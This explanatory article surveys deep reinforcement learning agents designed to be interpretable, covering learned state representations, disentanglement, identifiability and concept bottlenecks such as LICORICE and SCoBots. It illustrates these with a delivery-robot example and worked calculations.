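# Deep reinforcement learning agents that are readable by design: state representations, decomposed rewards, causal models and sub-goals

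## How a reinforcement learning agent chooses, and what it means for a choice to be readable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to take actions that earn it a numerical reward. The agent is not told which action is right, but shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward in the long run. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to represent what the agent learns. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2020) lists Atari games played from raw pixels, board games and robotic grasping among its successes. It also notes a drawback, which is that the agent's rule for choosing actions is encoded in thousands or even millions of network parameters that a person can't interpret.

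Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to make such choices understandable. Some methods analyse an agent after training. Others give the agent a part that people can understand from the start, and there are four main designs: a state made of meaningful variables, a value split by type of reward, a causal model of what actions change, and sub-goals that one policy sets for another.

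### States, rewards and Q-values

Researchers describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do in it. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state after the agent acts. A reward function gives the agent a number at every step. The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step the agent has to wait for it.

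The policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in a given state. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted future reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, define it in a form equivalent to this one, where *s* is the state, *a* the action, *r* the reward at each step, and E an average over everything that chance may bring:

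Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

An agent is at a fork in a maze, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. On the left is a coin that gives a reward of 1, and the game ends when the agent picks it up. The path on the right gives a reward of 0 for two steps and then 2 on the third. The Q-value of going left is 1. The Q-value of going right is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, so a reward-maximising agent goes right. With γ = 0.6, the Q-value of going right falls to 0.36 × 2 = 0.72, so the agent takes the coin.

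The agent does not know these numbers in advance and has to estimate them from experience. In Q-learning, the classic method, it corrects its estimate after every step. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule, in which α is the learning rate, s′ the next state and a′ an action available there:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Suppose the agent's estimate for going right is 1.0 and α is 0.1. It goes right, receives no reward, and arrives in a state whose best action it already values at 1.8. The agent then moves its estimate a tenth of the way from 1.0 to 0 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, which gives 1.062. After enough repetitions, the estimate settles at 1.62.

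### What the neural network replaces

A small maze needs only a short table of Q-values. There are too many possible camera images for a table to hold an entry for each, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that computes the Q-values for each state as the agent encounters it.

The Deep Q-Network, or DQN, does this for Q-values. It takes the state as input and outputs one Q-value per action, and the agent chooses the action with the highest Q-value. During training the agent stores its past steps in a replay buffer and draws samples from it. For each sample it compares the network's Q-value with a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the quantity that came to 1.62 in the maze, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared difference. A second copy of the network, the target network, supplies the Q-values inside the target so that the target doesn't change with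 every adjustment. Qing and colleagues note that methods of this kind only suit problems with a limited set of separate actions. A robot arm that must set several joints to exact angles needs a different kind of method.

Actor-critic methods learn the policy directly. One network, the actor, takes the state and outputs a probability for each action. Another, the critic, estimates how much reward lies ahead. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the agent's average in that state, and training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. If the actor in the maze goes right three times out of four, the state is worth 0.75 × 1.62 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.465. Going right then has an advantage of 0.155 and going left one of −0.465, so training makes the actor more likely to go right. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) also limits how far the policy may shift in one update. *A Survey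 on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) lists it among the most widely adopted algorithms.

Heuillet and colleagues observe that neither kind of agent is transparent by nature. Reinforcement learning also has a difficulty that ordinary classification lacks. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) traces it to the long-term consequences of actions, the dependence of actions and states on each other, and the agent's need to gather its own data by exploring. A network that labels X-ray images is finished once it produces a label, whereas an agent's action changes what the agent will face next, and the reason for that action may lie many steps ahead.

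### A robot at a junction

Imagine a delivery robot at a junction with 30% of its battery left. It has two actions, "charge" and "deliver". Its Q-value is 4.2 for charging and 2.6 for delivering, so it charges.

Anyone who sees the two numbers can tell which action the robot prefers, and that it prefers it by 1.6 units of discounted reward, but not why. A Q-value adds up different kinds of reward over time and averages over chance, and nobody can recover the parts from the total. The 1.62 in the maze came from a reward of 2 three steps down the path, but an immediate reward of 1.62, an 81% chance of an immediate 2, or a gain of 3 with a penalty of 1.38 would have produced the same value.

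The robot's 1.6 is just as ambiguous. It could mean that the battery would probably run flat on the way to the customer, that the charger is so close that the detour is negligible, or that the engineers set the bonus for docking too high and the robot has learned to collect it at every opportunity. The Q-values would look the same in all three cases, but only the third requires the engineers to repair the reward function.

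This ambiguity would exist even if the Q-values were stored in a fully visible table instead of a neural network. The network adds a separate problem, because nobody can tell whether the battery reading, the distance to the charger or some irrelevant patch of floor in the camera image affected the Q-values. The later sections examine whether each of the four designs can explain why the robot charged.

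### Built in, or fitted afterwards

An agent is readable by design, or intrinsically interpretable, if it has a part whose meaning people understand, either built in by its designers or trained together with the rest of the agent. A post-hoc explanation comes from analysing an agent after training. One typical example is the saliency map, an image that highlights the pixels that most influence the action. Another is the surrogate, a simple model such as a small decision tree, trained to imitate the network. Milani, Topin and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a surrogate explains the approximation, not the original policy. Researchers disagree about how far this counts against post-hoc methods in general.

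Terminology varies. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2024) reserves "interpretability" for the built-in property and "explainability" for the post-hoc operation, while Saulières uses "explanation" for both.

Agents that are "readable by design" also differ in how much of the path from observation to action a person can follow. *TREX* (2026), a paper on agents with several objectives, gives decision trees and policies written as programs as examples of intrinsic explainability. A person can follow a small decision tree from top to bottom. The four designs keep their neural networks and make only part of the agent readable. The robot might store its battery level in a clearly named variable, then turn that variable into an action through a network that nobody can follow.

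Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the robot charged at this junction, while a global explanation covers the whole policy, such as the conditions under which the robot charges. Someone who knows that the robot always charges when its battery is below 35% can work out why it charged at this junction, but an explanation of that single stop does not reveal the general rule. Heuillet and colleagues class reward decomposition and causal models of actions as local.

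Heuillet and colleagues distinguish five groups of readers who want different things from an explanation: domain experts, affected users, developers, executives and regulators. They criticize work on learned representations and on hierarchies of goals for mostly serving technical experts. Evidence about readers is limited, since only 55 of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field include a user study.

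An explanation can be clear and still be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually determined the action. Suppose the robot's screen shows "charging because the battery is low", but the network responded to the charger's green light in the camera image and would have docked with a full battery too. The message is plausible but unfaithful. Milani and colleagues warn against such plausible rationalisations because they can raise people's trust without justifying it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language-processing software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) ask researchers to keep faithfulness separate from the other qualities of a good explanation. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since a strict yes-or-no standard may be unrealistic for any method to meet.

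Cheng and colleagues describe a common test in which researchers remove the inputs that an explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent's performance drops. Researchers can also remove the inputs marked as unimportant, which should make little difference. An agent with a readable part can still do badly on this test, because the information that decides the action may bypass that part.

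### Four places for structure

Heuillet and colleagues divide the field into transparent algorithms and post-hoc methods, and sort the transparent ones into three branches. In the first, representation learning, the agent compresses its raw observations into a few meaningful numbers, such as a position (x, y) in place of thousands of pixels. In the second, the agent learns an explanation together with its policy, which requires someone to supply knowledge about the task, such as the types of reward or the relationships between variables. The third uses hierarchical goals, with a high-level policy that divides the task into sub-goals and a low-level policy that pursues them one by one. Most of the transparent algorithms they reviewed fit only one task, though they usually matched the state of the art on that task.

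The middle branch groups two different kinds of explanation, value split by reward type and causal models of actions, because in both cases the agent learns the explanation during training. A list of rewards shows what the agent stands to gain, while a causal model shows what an action does to the world. An engineer looking for a badly set docking bonus needs the list of rewards.

Newer surveys classify methods differently. Cheng and colleagues divide explanations into four levels, based on whether they point to features of the input, critical states in a run, influential training data, or the model itself. Policies that explain themselves appear only at the last level, mainly as decision trees and extracted rules. *SPOTting the Future* (2026), a paper on explaining agents by looking ahead, adopts this scheme. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers and classifies methods by what they explain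 and how. He counts 176 works on whole policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences of actions, and says that the field has no agreed taxonomy.

Surveys draw the line between built-in and post-hoc methods in different places. Heuillet and colleagues class learned state representations as transparent algorithms. Saulières classes them as surrogates because they turn an unreadable description of the problem into a readable one, a step he likens to a post-hoc method. Surveys also classify sub-goals differently. One robot-arm agent that works through sub-goals appears under hierarchical goals in the 2020 survey, beside reward decomposition in Milani and colleagues' survey, and among interpretable policies in Saulières's.

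Qing and colleagues sort methods by the component each makes understandable (agent model, reward, state or task), and a similar grouping is the most practical way to compare designs. Designers can add structure to the agent's state representation, its reward, its model of what its actions will change, or its current sub-goal, and each of these helps answer a different question about the robot.

| Place for structure | Readable part | Question about the robot | Branch in Heuillet and colleagues | Target and method in Saulières |
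|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | A state made of meaningful variables | Which facts about the situation could it use? | Representation learning | Whole policy, through a human-readable decision problem |
| What it values | A Q-value for each type of reward | What does charging gain or cost, compared with delivering? | Explanation learned with the policy | Single action, through expected rewards |
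| What it expects actions to change | A causal model of actions | What would charging bring about? | Explanation learned with the policy | Single action, through expected states |
| What it is trying to reach | A sub-goal | What is it heading for at the moment? | Hierarchical goals | Whole policy, through an interpretable policy |

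## Learning a compact state that people can inspect

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. To choose between charging and delivering, a robot needs only a handful of facts, such as where it is, where the customer is and how full its battery is. State representation learning trains a neural network, the encoder, to turn each image into a short list of numbers that contains such facts. The policy then picks an action from that list and never sees the image. Lesort, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018), in *State Representation Learning for Control*, write the encoder as a function φ from an observation *o* to a state *s*:

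s = φ(o)

If engineers knew the true position and battery level behind every image, they could train the encoder on those values. Lesort and colleagues survey the harder case, where those values are unknown and the encoder must learn from the images, actions and sometimes rewards that the robot already records. Researchers mainly want compact states because policies learn faster from a few numbers than from pixels, but they also hope people will find the numbers easier to interpret.

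### What an encoder can learn from

Suppose the delivery robot's camera can see a small battery gauge on the robot's body. Whether the battery level ends up in the state depends on the training signal.

With **reconstruction**, a second network, the decoder, redraws the image from the state. The pair is an auto-encoder, and training reduces the difference between the original image *o* and the redrawn image ô:

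L = ‖o − ô‖²

The state is too short to store the whole image, so it has to contain whatever helps most in redrawing it. The loss counts every pixel equally, so omitting a 100-pixel gauge that fills 0.2% of the image barely raises the loss. Raffin, Hill and colleagues (2018) observed in *S-RL Toolbox*, a collection of simulated robots and tools for testing learned states, that auto-encoders do not redraw objects that are too small, which is a problem when the task depends on them.

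A **forward model** predicts the next state from the current state and the action:

L = ‖f(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖²

This loss favours the robot's position and battery level over the movements of passers-by, because only the first two follow predictably from the robot's actions. Designers often make *f* linear, so that actions have simple effects in the learned state. On its own, however, the loss can be minimised by a useless encoder that outputs the same numbers for every image, since this makes prediction perfect. In the toolbox experiments, Raffin and colleagues took images that were neighbours in the learned state and measured the squared distance between their true positions. For a mobile robot with a fixed target, the average was 0.51 with a forward model alone and 0.019 with an inverse model, against 0.010 for the true state.

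An **inverse model** guesses which action the robot took between two successive states:

L = −log p(aₜ | sₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The loss is large when the model gives a low probability to the action the robot took. The state must contain the robot's position to distinguish a move left from a move right. It doesn't need to contain the location of the customer's door, because no action moves the door. The state could also include the battery level, since charging raises it and driving lowers it, but only if the robot's position is not enough to identify the action.

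**Reward prediction** trains the encoder to produce a state that predicts the reward, using a loss of the same form, −log p(rₜ | s). If the robot earns a reward for reaching the door, the loss encourages the encoder to include the door in the state. A penalty for letting the battery run flat would likewise encourage it to include the gauge, provided this happened often enough in the training data. The resulting state is tied to one task, and the loss doesn't determine how information is arranged among the state's numbers.

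Designers can also write down **priors**, general assumptions about how a sensible state behaves. The slowness prior assumes that important quantities change gradually, and its loss is the average of ‖sₜ₊₁ − sₜ‖². A constant state would satisfy it perfectly, so Lesort and colleagues describe a variability prior to counterbalance it. The variability loss is the average of e^(−‖s₁ − s₂‖) over pairs of moments, and it falls as the states spread out. The proportionality prior assumes that the same action always changes the state by the same amount, and the repeatability prior adds that in similar states the change also has the same direction. The causality prior separates two states if the same action earned different rewards in them.

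### A state split between two jobs

These signals tend to capture different facts, so it is natural to combine them. The simplest way is to add the losses and apply the sum to the whole state. *Decoupling feature extraction from policy learning* (Raffin, Hill and colleagues, 2019) compared this with a split state, in which each loss applies to only part of the state. Reconstruction and reward prediction shaped 198 of the state's 200 numbers, and the inverse model shaped the other two, which were meant to hold the robot's position. One shared network computed both parts. The inverse loss had a weight of 2 and the other losses had a weight of 1 each, to bring them all to a similar size.

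They first trained each encoder on 20,000 images from a robot acting at random, then used PPO to train a policy on the finished state. In the simple tasks they used, a robot earned +1 for each step at a target, −1 for hitting an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The target moved to a new random place for each episode.

The researchers used a measure called ground-truth correlation to see what a learned state contained. For each true variable, such as the robot's x-coordinate, it gives the strongest correlation, ignoring sign, with any single number in the state. The table shows the results for a simulated three-wheeled robot whose maximum reward was about 250 per episode.

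| State | Robot position (x, y) | Target position (x, y) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 243.7 |
| Encoder trained on true positions | 0.69, 0.73 | 0.60, 0.61 | 243.9 |
| Split state | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.61, 0.73 | 237.8 |
| Auto-encoder | 0.50, 0.54 | 0.20, 0.25 | 230.3 |
| All losses on one state | 0.95, 0.96 | 0.22, 0.20 | 216.8 |
| Untrained random encoder | 0.59, 0.54 | 0.50, 0.42 | 201.5 |
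| Priors | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.54 | −1.1 |

A policy trained directly on pixels earned 185.2. The priors failed because they produced a separate cluster of states for each episode, so what the policy learned with the target in one place did not carry over to episodes with the target elsewhere.

The split state was the best of those learned without true positions, and the two numbers reserved for the robot encoded its position almost perfectly. Experiments in a similar navigation task support the explanation based on training signals. Adding an inverse loss to an auto-encoder, applied to a separate part of the state, raised the correlation with the robot's position from about 0.5 to 0.94. Adding reward prediction instead raised the correlation with the target's x-coordinate from 0.24 to 0.70.

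The split state's advantage in reward was less consistent. In that navigation task, it ended with about the same reward as raw pixels (232.1 against 231.5) but learned faster, reaching 205.5 after a million steps against 136.3 for pixels. In a robot arm task with a maximum reward of 5, it scored 3.7 against 2.6 for pixels, but an untrained random encoder scored 4.1. Raffin and colleagues suggest that random encoders do well when the images are simple enough. They also replayed policies from the simulated three-wheeled robot on a real one. Policies trained on the split state behaved more steadily than those trained on pixels, though this finding is based on only eight runs.

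A readable state also doesn't guarantee a high reward. The toolbox paper by Raffin and colleagues presents a high average correlation as a good indicator of reward, but in the table the auto-encoder had much lower correlations than the state shaped by all the losses combined and still earned more reward. No policy could collect 230 points without information about the target's position, so the auto-encoder's state must have contained that position, spread over many numbers, none of which tracked it closely.

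### Plots and sliders

The toolbox offers three ways to look at a learned state. A live plot draws the path through the state space as the robot moves, so an engineer can see whether a smooth drive produces a smooth curve. A scatter plot shows recorded states as points coloured by reward, and clicking a point shows the image it came from. Sliders let the engineer set the state's values by hand, and the decoder draws the matching image. If the model has no decoder, the tool shows the recorded image whose state is nearest.

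These tools can make the meaning of a small state clear. With a fixed target, Raffin and colleagues combined a forward and an inverse model to learn a state of two numbers, each of which correlated almost perfectly with one of the robot's coordinates. The live plot exposed a fault in the auto-encoders, whose states jumped during continuous motion even though their redrawn images were accurate. The sliders revealed another fault. Changing one number in an auto-encoder's state moved both the robot and the target in the redrawn image, so a person can't give that number a sensible name.

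A large state is also hard to inspect. The navigation task has four relevant quantities, but the state needed at least 50 numbers for the policy to do well. Trying 200 sliders is tedious, and a plot has to compress that many dimensions into two or three combined axes, which may not mean anything. Ground-truth correlation can identify which of the 200 numbers tracks a given quantity, but only where someone has recorded the true values, as in a simulator.

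### Disentanglement and the β-VAE

Ideally, one slider would change one thing. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, define a disentangled representation as one in which each number responds to a single underlying factor and hardly changes with the others. Their method is based on the variational auto-encoder, or VAE. For each number in the state, a VAE's encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random value drawn from that range. The β-VAE minimises

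L = reconstruction error + β · KL( q(s | o) ‖ N(0, I) )

The second term measures how far the encoder's output for an image differs from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and spread 1, in every dimension. For a single number with mean μ and spread σ, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1). If μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, the penalty is zero, but the number contains no information about the image. A number with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 specifies a value precisely and has a penalty of 3.8. The term therefore penalizes information, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 1 the method is an ordinary VAE.

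Burgess and colleagues trained both versions on images of a blurred spot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE encoded the position in four numbers. With β = 150, the model used two, and changing either one shifted the spot smoothly.

Their explanation is that the model passes on information only when it improves the redrawn image enough to outweigh the penalty for sending it. They gave a simplified model the true factors behind pictures of small shapes and slowly raised the amount of information it could pass on. It transmitted position first, then size, shape and finally rotation, in order of how much each improved the redrawn image. The factors therefore need different levels of precision, and because the encoder can only set the spread of each number separately, it does best to give each factor its own number. The experiment supports the claim about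 the order, but the model received the factors already separated, so the idea that this pressure leads it to give each factor its own number remains a hypothesis.

A high β also blurs the images. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) shows why, by splitting the average of the KL term into two parts:

average KL = I(o; s) + KL( q(s) ‖ p(s) )

Here p(s) is the standard bell curve and q(s) is the distribution of states over all images. Penalizing the right-hand term encourages the numbers in the state to be independent. The other term, I(o; s), is the information the state contains about the image, and *Disentangling by Factorising* points out that a higher β reduces this too. Encoding a small battery gauge improves the redrawn image so little that the gauge would be among the first details lost. Burgess and colleagues ease the trade-off by gradually increasing, during training, the amount of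 information the state can hold.

### Why readable axes are not guaranteed

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that images alone can't settle which axes are the right ones. Suppose two independent factors determine every image, the battery level *b* and the distance *d* to the customer, each scaled to follow a standard bell curve. Now define two new quantities:

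u = (b + d)/√2,  v = (b − d)/√2

Like *b* and *d*, *u* and *v* are independent and follow standard bell curves. A nearly empty robot far from the customer (b = −1, d = 1) and a well-charged robot close by (b = 1, d = −1) both have u = 0. Moving a slider for *u* would change the gauge and the distance together. But a decoder that converts *u* and *v* back into *b* and *d* before drawing produces exactly the same images, equally often. However many images the engineers collect, they will fit both descriptions equally well.

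The theorem extends this beyond bell curves. Any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be mixed in infinitely many ways that make every new quantity depend on every old one but leave the overall distribution unchanged. Disentanglement is therefore impossible without further assumptions about both the model and the data. It could still succeed in practice, because real images may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. Locatello and colleagues therefore also ran a large experiment.

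They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six settings for each, 50 random starting points and seven sets of images. Method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. They also found no reliable way to recognise a good run without labels. An engineer who trained 50 encoders for the delivery robot might well get one with a clean battery axis, but would need battery readings to find it. The scores are also open to dispute. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a later and longer study, reports that different measures of disentanglement do not always give consistent results.

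### What actions and labels add

Locatello and colleagues studied collections of separate images and named three promising remedies: interaction with the environment, weak labels and the order of events. A robot already interacts with its environment and observes events in order. If it stays in place while its battery charges, *b* changes and *d* does not, which gives a reason to prefer *b* and *d* to the mixtures *u* and *v*. One method in the survey by Lesort and colleagues applies this idea by training a separate policy for each number in the state and rewarding the policy for changing only that number.

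Such data are enough if they make the hidden variables identifiable, which means that the data and the stated assumptions determine the variables up to some harmless change, such as a different scale. Much of the work on identifiability belongs to causal representation learning, which tries to recover hidden variables and the causal links between them, often using interventions (outside changes to the variables). *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarises several identifiability results. In one linear setting, one intervention per variable is sufficient, and in the worst case necessary, when each intervention sets its variable regardless of its usual causes. Another result uses pairs of observations from before and after an unknown intervention.

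A robot's actions rarely change only one variable. Driving, for example, changes both position and battery level. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) allows interventions on several variables at once, even when it is not known which ones, and shows that under its assumptions the number of different intervention settings needed grows only logarithmically with the number of variables.

*Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn distinct behaviours, or skills, without task reward. The encoder learns to tell from two successive observations which skill the agent was using. If the skills are diverse enough, and several assumptions about their effects hold, the encoder recovers the true state up to a linear transformation. That is useful for learning, but the axes can still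 be unreadable, as with *u* and *v*, which are a linear transformation of *b* and *d*. A few labels would fix this. In the ideal case without noise, an engineer could use five suitably varied images with known battery readings to find the combination of four numbers that gives the battery level.

Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) give a stronger guarantee in *I Act Therefore I Am*. They take a kind of forward model called a joint-embedding predictive architecture and add a term that rewards variety in the states, which rules out the useless solution of giving every situation the same state. They show that a learned state can predict accurately and preserve information while its numbers still mix the true variables. But if actions change the variables' behaviour in sufficiently different ways, each learned number corresponds to exactly one true variable. The order of the numbers remains unknown, and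 each number's scale may be stretched or reversed. They report that experiments on synthetic systems agree with the theory and that recovery of the variables also improved on visual benchmarks.

The theorem's guarantee depends on demanding conditions. The image must show the whole state, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the battery if the robot can't see its gauge. For *n* variables, there must be at least 2n + 1 suitable actions. A robot with only "charge" and "deliver" has too few even for one variable, though separate steering and speed commands could supply more. In the version with bell-curve noise, actions must change how unpredictable each variable is as well as its average. For example, driving fast would have to make the battery drain more erratically as well as more quickly. The guarantee also applies to an encoder that has reached the best possible value of its training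 objective, which can't be assumed of a real network.

Under these conditions, someone still has to work out which number represents the battery. If designers have labels for every image, they can train each number to match a named quantity from the start, as in policies built on named concepts.

### The robot's battery coordinate

Suppose training went well, and the delivery robot's encoder outputs four numbers. An engineer compares them with the battery log and finds that the third closely tracks the battery level. At the junction, the decoder draws the battery gauge at 30%, and changing the third number changes only the gauge. The engineer knows from this that the battery level was available to the policy when the robot decided to charge.

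Heuillet and colleagues hope that learned states can help people understand how an agent interprets its observations and what is relevant to its actions. The battery coordinate helps with the first, but shows little about what mattered to the robot's choice. One policy might prefer charging by 1.6 at 30% battery and prefer delivering at 90%. Another might ignore the battery coordinate and prefer charging by 1.6 at any level, because the charger is close. At this junction, with 30% battery, both policies give the same Q-values, and the plots and sliders look the same. This is unavoidable in Raffin and colleagues' design, because the encoder is finished before the policy's training starts. The state also wouldn't reveal an oversized docking bonus, because the bonus is part of the reward.

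The state can still rule out some explanations, because the policy has no other input and a fact missing from the state can't affect the action. If two images differ only in the colour of the charger's light and the encoder gives both the same four numbers, the light can't have affected the action. But even if none of the four numbers had tracked the battery level, it could still have been spread across several of them, like the target's position in the auto-encoder. A better check, which Lesort and colleagues describe for learned states in general, is to train a separate model to predict the true value from the whole state. If that model predicts the battery level well on new images, the state contains the information. Otherwise the information is probably missing, although a more powerful model might still find it.

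## Policies that act through named objects and concepts

Designers often know in advance which facts should matter to an agent. For the delivery robot, these might be whether the battery is low, whether the charger is free and whether the customer is near. A concept bottleneck is a layer of named, human-readable quantities like these, and the agent chooses its action from these quantities alone. An engineer doesn't have to search the agent's state for the battery level after training, because the layer has a named place for it from the start. The engineer can also overwrite the value and see whether the agent acts differently.

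### From observation to concepts to action

The policy has two parts. A concept predictor *g* turns the observation into a list of concept values, and a second network *f* computes the action from that list alone:

π(s) = f(g(s))

At the junction, *g* might turn the camera image into "battery low = 0.9", "charger free = 1.0" and "customer near = 0.2". The network *f* receives only these three numbers, so a patch of floor in the image can affect the action only by changing one of them.

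Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, give the loss that earlier researchers used to train both parts together:

L = L_RL + λ L_C

L_RL is the loss of the chosen reinforcement learning algorithm. L_C measures how far the predicted concepts are from the correct ones, and λ sets the weight of this error. For a continuous concept, such as speed, L_C is the squared error. For a category, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that *g* assigns to the correct label. If the battery is low, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.105, and a prediction of 0.5 gives 0.693. Without L_C, the policy could still learn to earn reward, but nothing would make the first number represent the battery's state.

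In the agents that Ye and colleagues trained, *f* is a neural network with two layers of 64 units, so a person can read its inputs but not follow its calculation. The critic uses image features from before the bottleneck, because the concepts may omit details that affect its estimate. An agent that chooses actions by their Q-values, like the delivery robot, would need the bottleneck inside its Q-network.

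### Where the labels come from

The joint loss needs the correct concept values as labels for every state the agent meets in training. A simulator can supply them from its own program, but a robot in a real corridor has no such source. When Ye and colleagues ran an earlier method of this kind, it used between 1 million and 15 million labels per task, far more than people could provide.

LICORICE reduces the number of labels needed by alternating between learning concepts and learning behaviour. In each round, the program runs the current policy and keeps a random sample of the states it visits, since consecutive states look nearly identical and labelling them all would be wasteful. Five concept predictors then vote on each sampled state, and the program requests labels where they disagree most. If three predict that a door is open and two that it is closed, the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.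 Next, the program trains *g* on all labels so far, freezes it, and trains *f* with PPO. The improved policy reaches new states, which the program can sample in the next round.

Labelling in rounds matters most when the agent visits different states as its policy improves. In PixelCartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, an agent that used all 500 labels on the first states it met earned 23% of the attainable reward, while LICORICE earned 100% with the same number of labels. In DoorKey, where the agent must fetch a key to get through a door, random sampling mattered more than the rounds, and removing it reduced the reward from 99% to 78%.

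Ye and colleagues also replaced the correct labels with answers from GPT-4o, a vision-language model released in 2024. The table gives reward as a share of PPO's reward with the true concepts as input. Concept error is the share of wrong values, except in PixelCartPole, where it is the mean squared error.

| Task | Labels | Reward, correct labels | Concept error | Reward, GPT-4o labels | GPT-4o's labelling error |
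|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 500 | 100% | 0.02 | 6% | 0.24 |
| DoorKey | 300 | 99% | 5% | 83% | 30% |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 99% | 0% | 88% | 13% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 100% | 5% | 22% | 82% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 100% | 24% | 13% | 87% |

GPT-4o could locate the cart and the pole but not judge how fast they were moving, which requires comparing several images. Newer models may well do better. In place of human labels, the experiment used error-free labels taken from the games' source code and memory, so it doesn't show how well the method copes with human errors.

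### Objects and the relations between them

Labels are unnecessary if the agent only needs to treat a scene as a set of things that affect each other. Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built such an agent with self-attention, a mechanism that lets each part of a scene draw information from the others. The agent turns an image into a set of vectors, called entities, and computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v* from each. In the standard form of self-attention, entity *i* draws on entity *j* with the weight

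w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where *d* is the length of a key. The new vector for entity *i* is the sum of all the values *v*, each multiplied by its weight. If the robot's scaled scores are 2 for the charger and 0 for both the customer's door and a passer-by, the charger gets a weight of 0.79 and the other two get 0.11 each.

The agent learned Box-World, a navigation and planning task, from less experience than the baselines and handled more complex scenes than it had seen in training. It also achieved the best results to date on six small tasks in the strategy game StarCraft II, and beat human grandmasters' scores on four of them. Zambaldi and colleagues describe its solutions in Box-World as interpretable. The 2019 version, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Relational Inductive Biases*, adds that the agent's internal representations reflected the structure of the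 problem and the agent's intentions. But the entities have no names. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that they are feature vectors that a convolutional network computes from pixels. The weights show that one region of the image drew on another, but a person inspecting them still has to work out what the regions contain and how they are related.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, name both the objects and the relations. Their Successive Concept Bottleneck agents, or SCoBots, have two bottlenecks in a row:

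image → objects → relations → action

Each object is described by its type, position, previous position, size, colour and orientation. Fixed formulas use these properties to compute relations, such as the horizontal distance between two objects or the speed of one. A small neural network learns to choose actions from the relations with PPO, and a decision tree is then trained to imitate it. The tree replaces the network in choosing actions, so anyone reading the tree is reading the actual policy. In the game Skiing, for example, one branch steers right when the skier is more than 15 pixels from the left flag.

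In Pong, this exposed a fault that nobody had noticed. The player has to return a ball past an opponent's paddle, but the tree chose moves mainly from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball so closely that the heights of its paddle and the ball have a correlation of 99.6%. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, the SCoBot's score fell to the level of random play.

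Ordinary agents trained on pixels failed in the same way. Their saliency maps had marked the ball and both paddles as relevant, which looked sensible and did not reveal the problem. The researchers fixed the SCoBot by removing the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. The retrained agent scored 17.5 in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against the invisible opponent.

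### Which concepts to keep

The deletion in Pong worked because a person recognised the opponent's paddle as the wrong thing to rely on. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automate the choice of concepts from a longer list of yes-or-no candidates. Their criterion is that two states with the same concept values should have similar Q-values. For any two states *s* and *s′* they define a distance:

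D(s, s′) = max over actions of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

At 30% battery, the robot's Q-values are 4.2 for charging and 2.6 for delivering. If they are 3.0 and 5.0 at 90% battery in the same place, they differ by 1.2 for charging and 2.4 for delivering, and the distance between the two states is the larger difference, 2.4. Without a concept that separates these states, the policy must treat them alike. The abstraction error ε is the largest distance between any two states that the chosen concepts fail to separate. The algorithm searches for a set of at most *k* concepts that minimizes ε.

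Raman and colleagues illustrate the difference with four positions in a ring, where only positions 1 and 3 give a reward. With the concept "even number", an agent can tell when to move and when to stay, and its policy has an average value of 9.5. With the concept "divisible by three", the agent cannot distinguish position 1 from positions 2 and 4, so it leaves a position where it should have stayed, and the value drops to 9.1.

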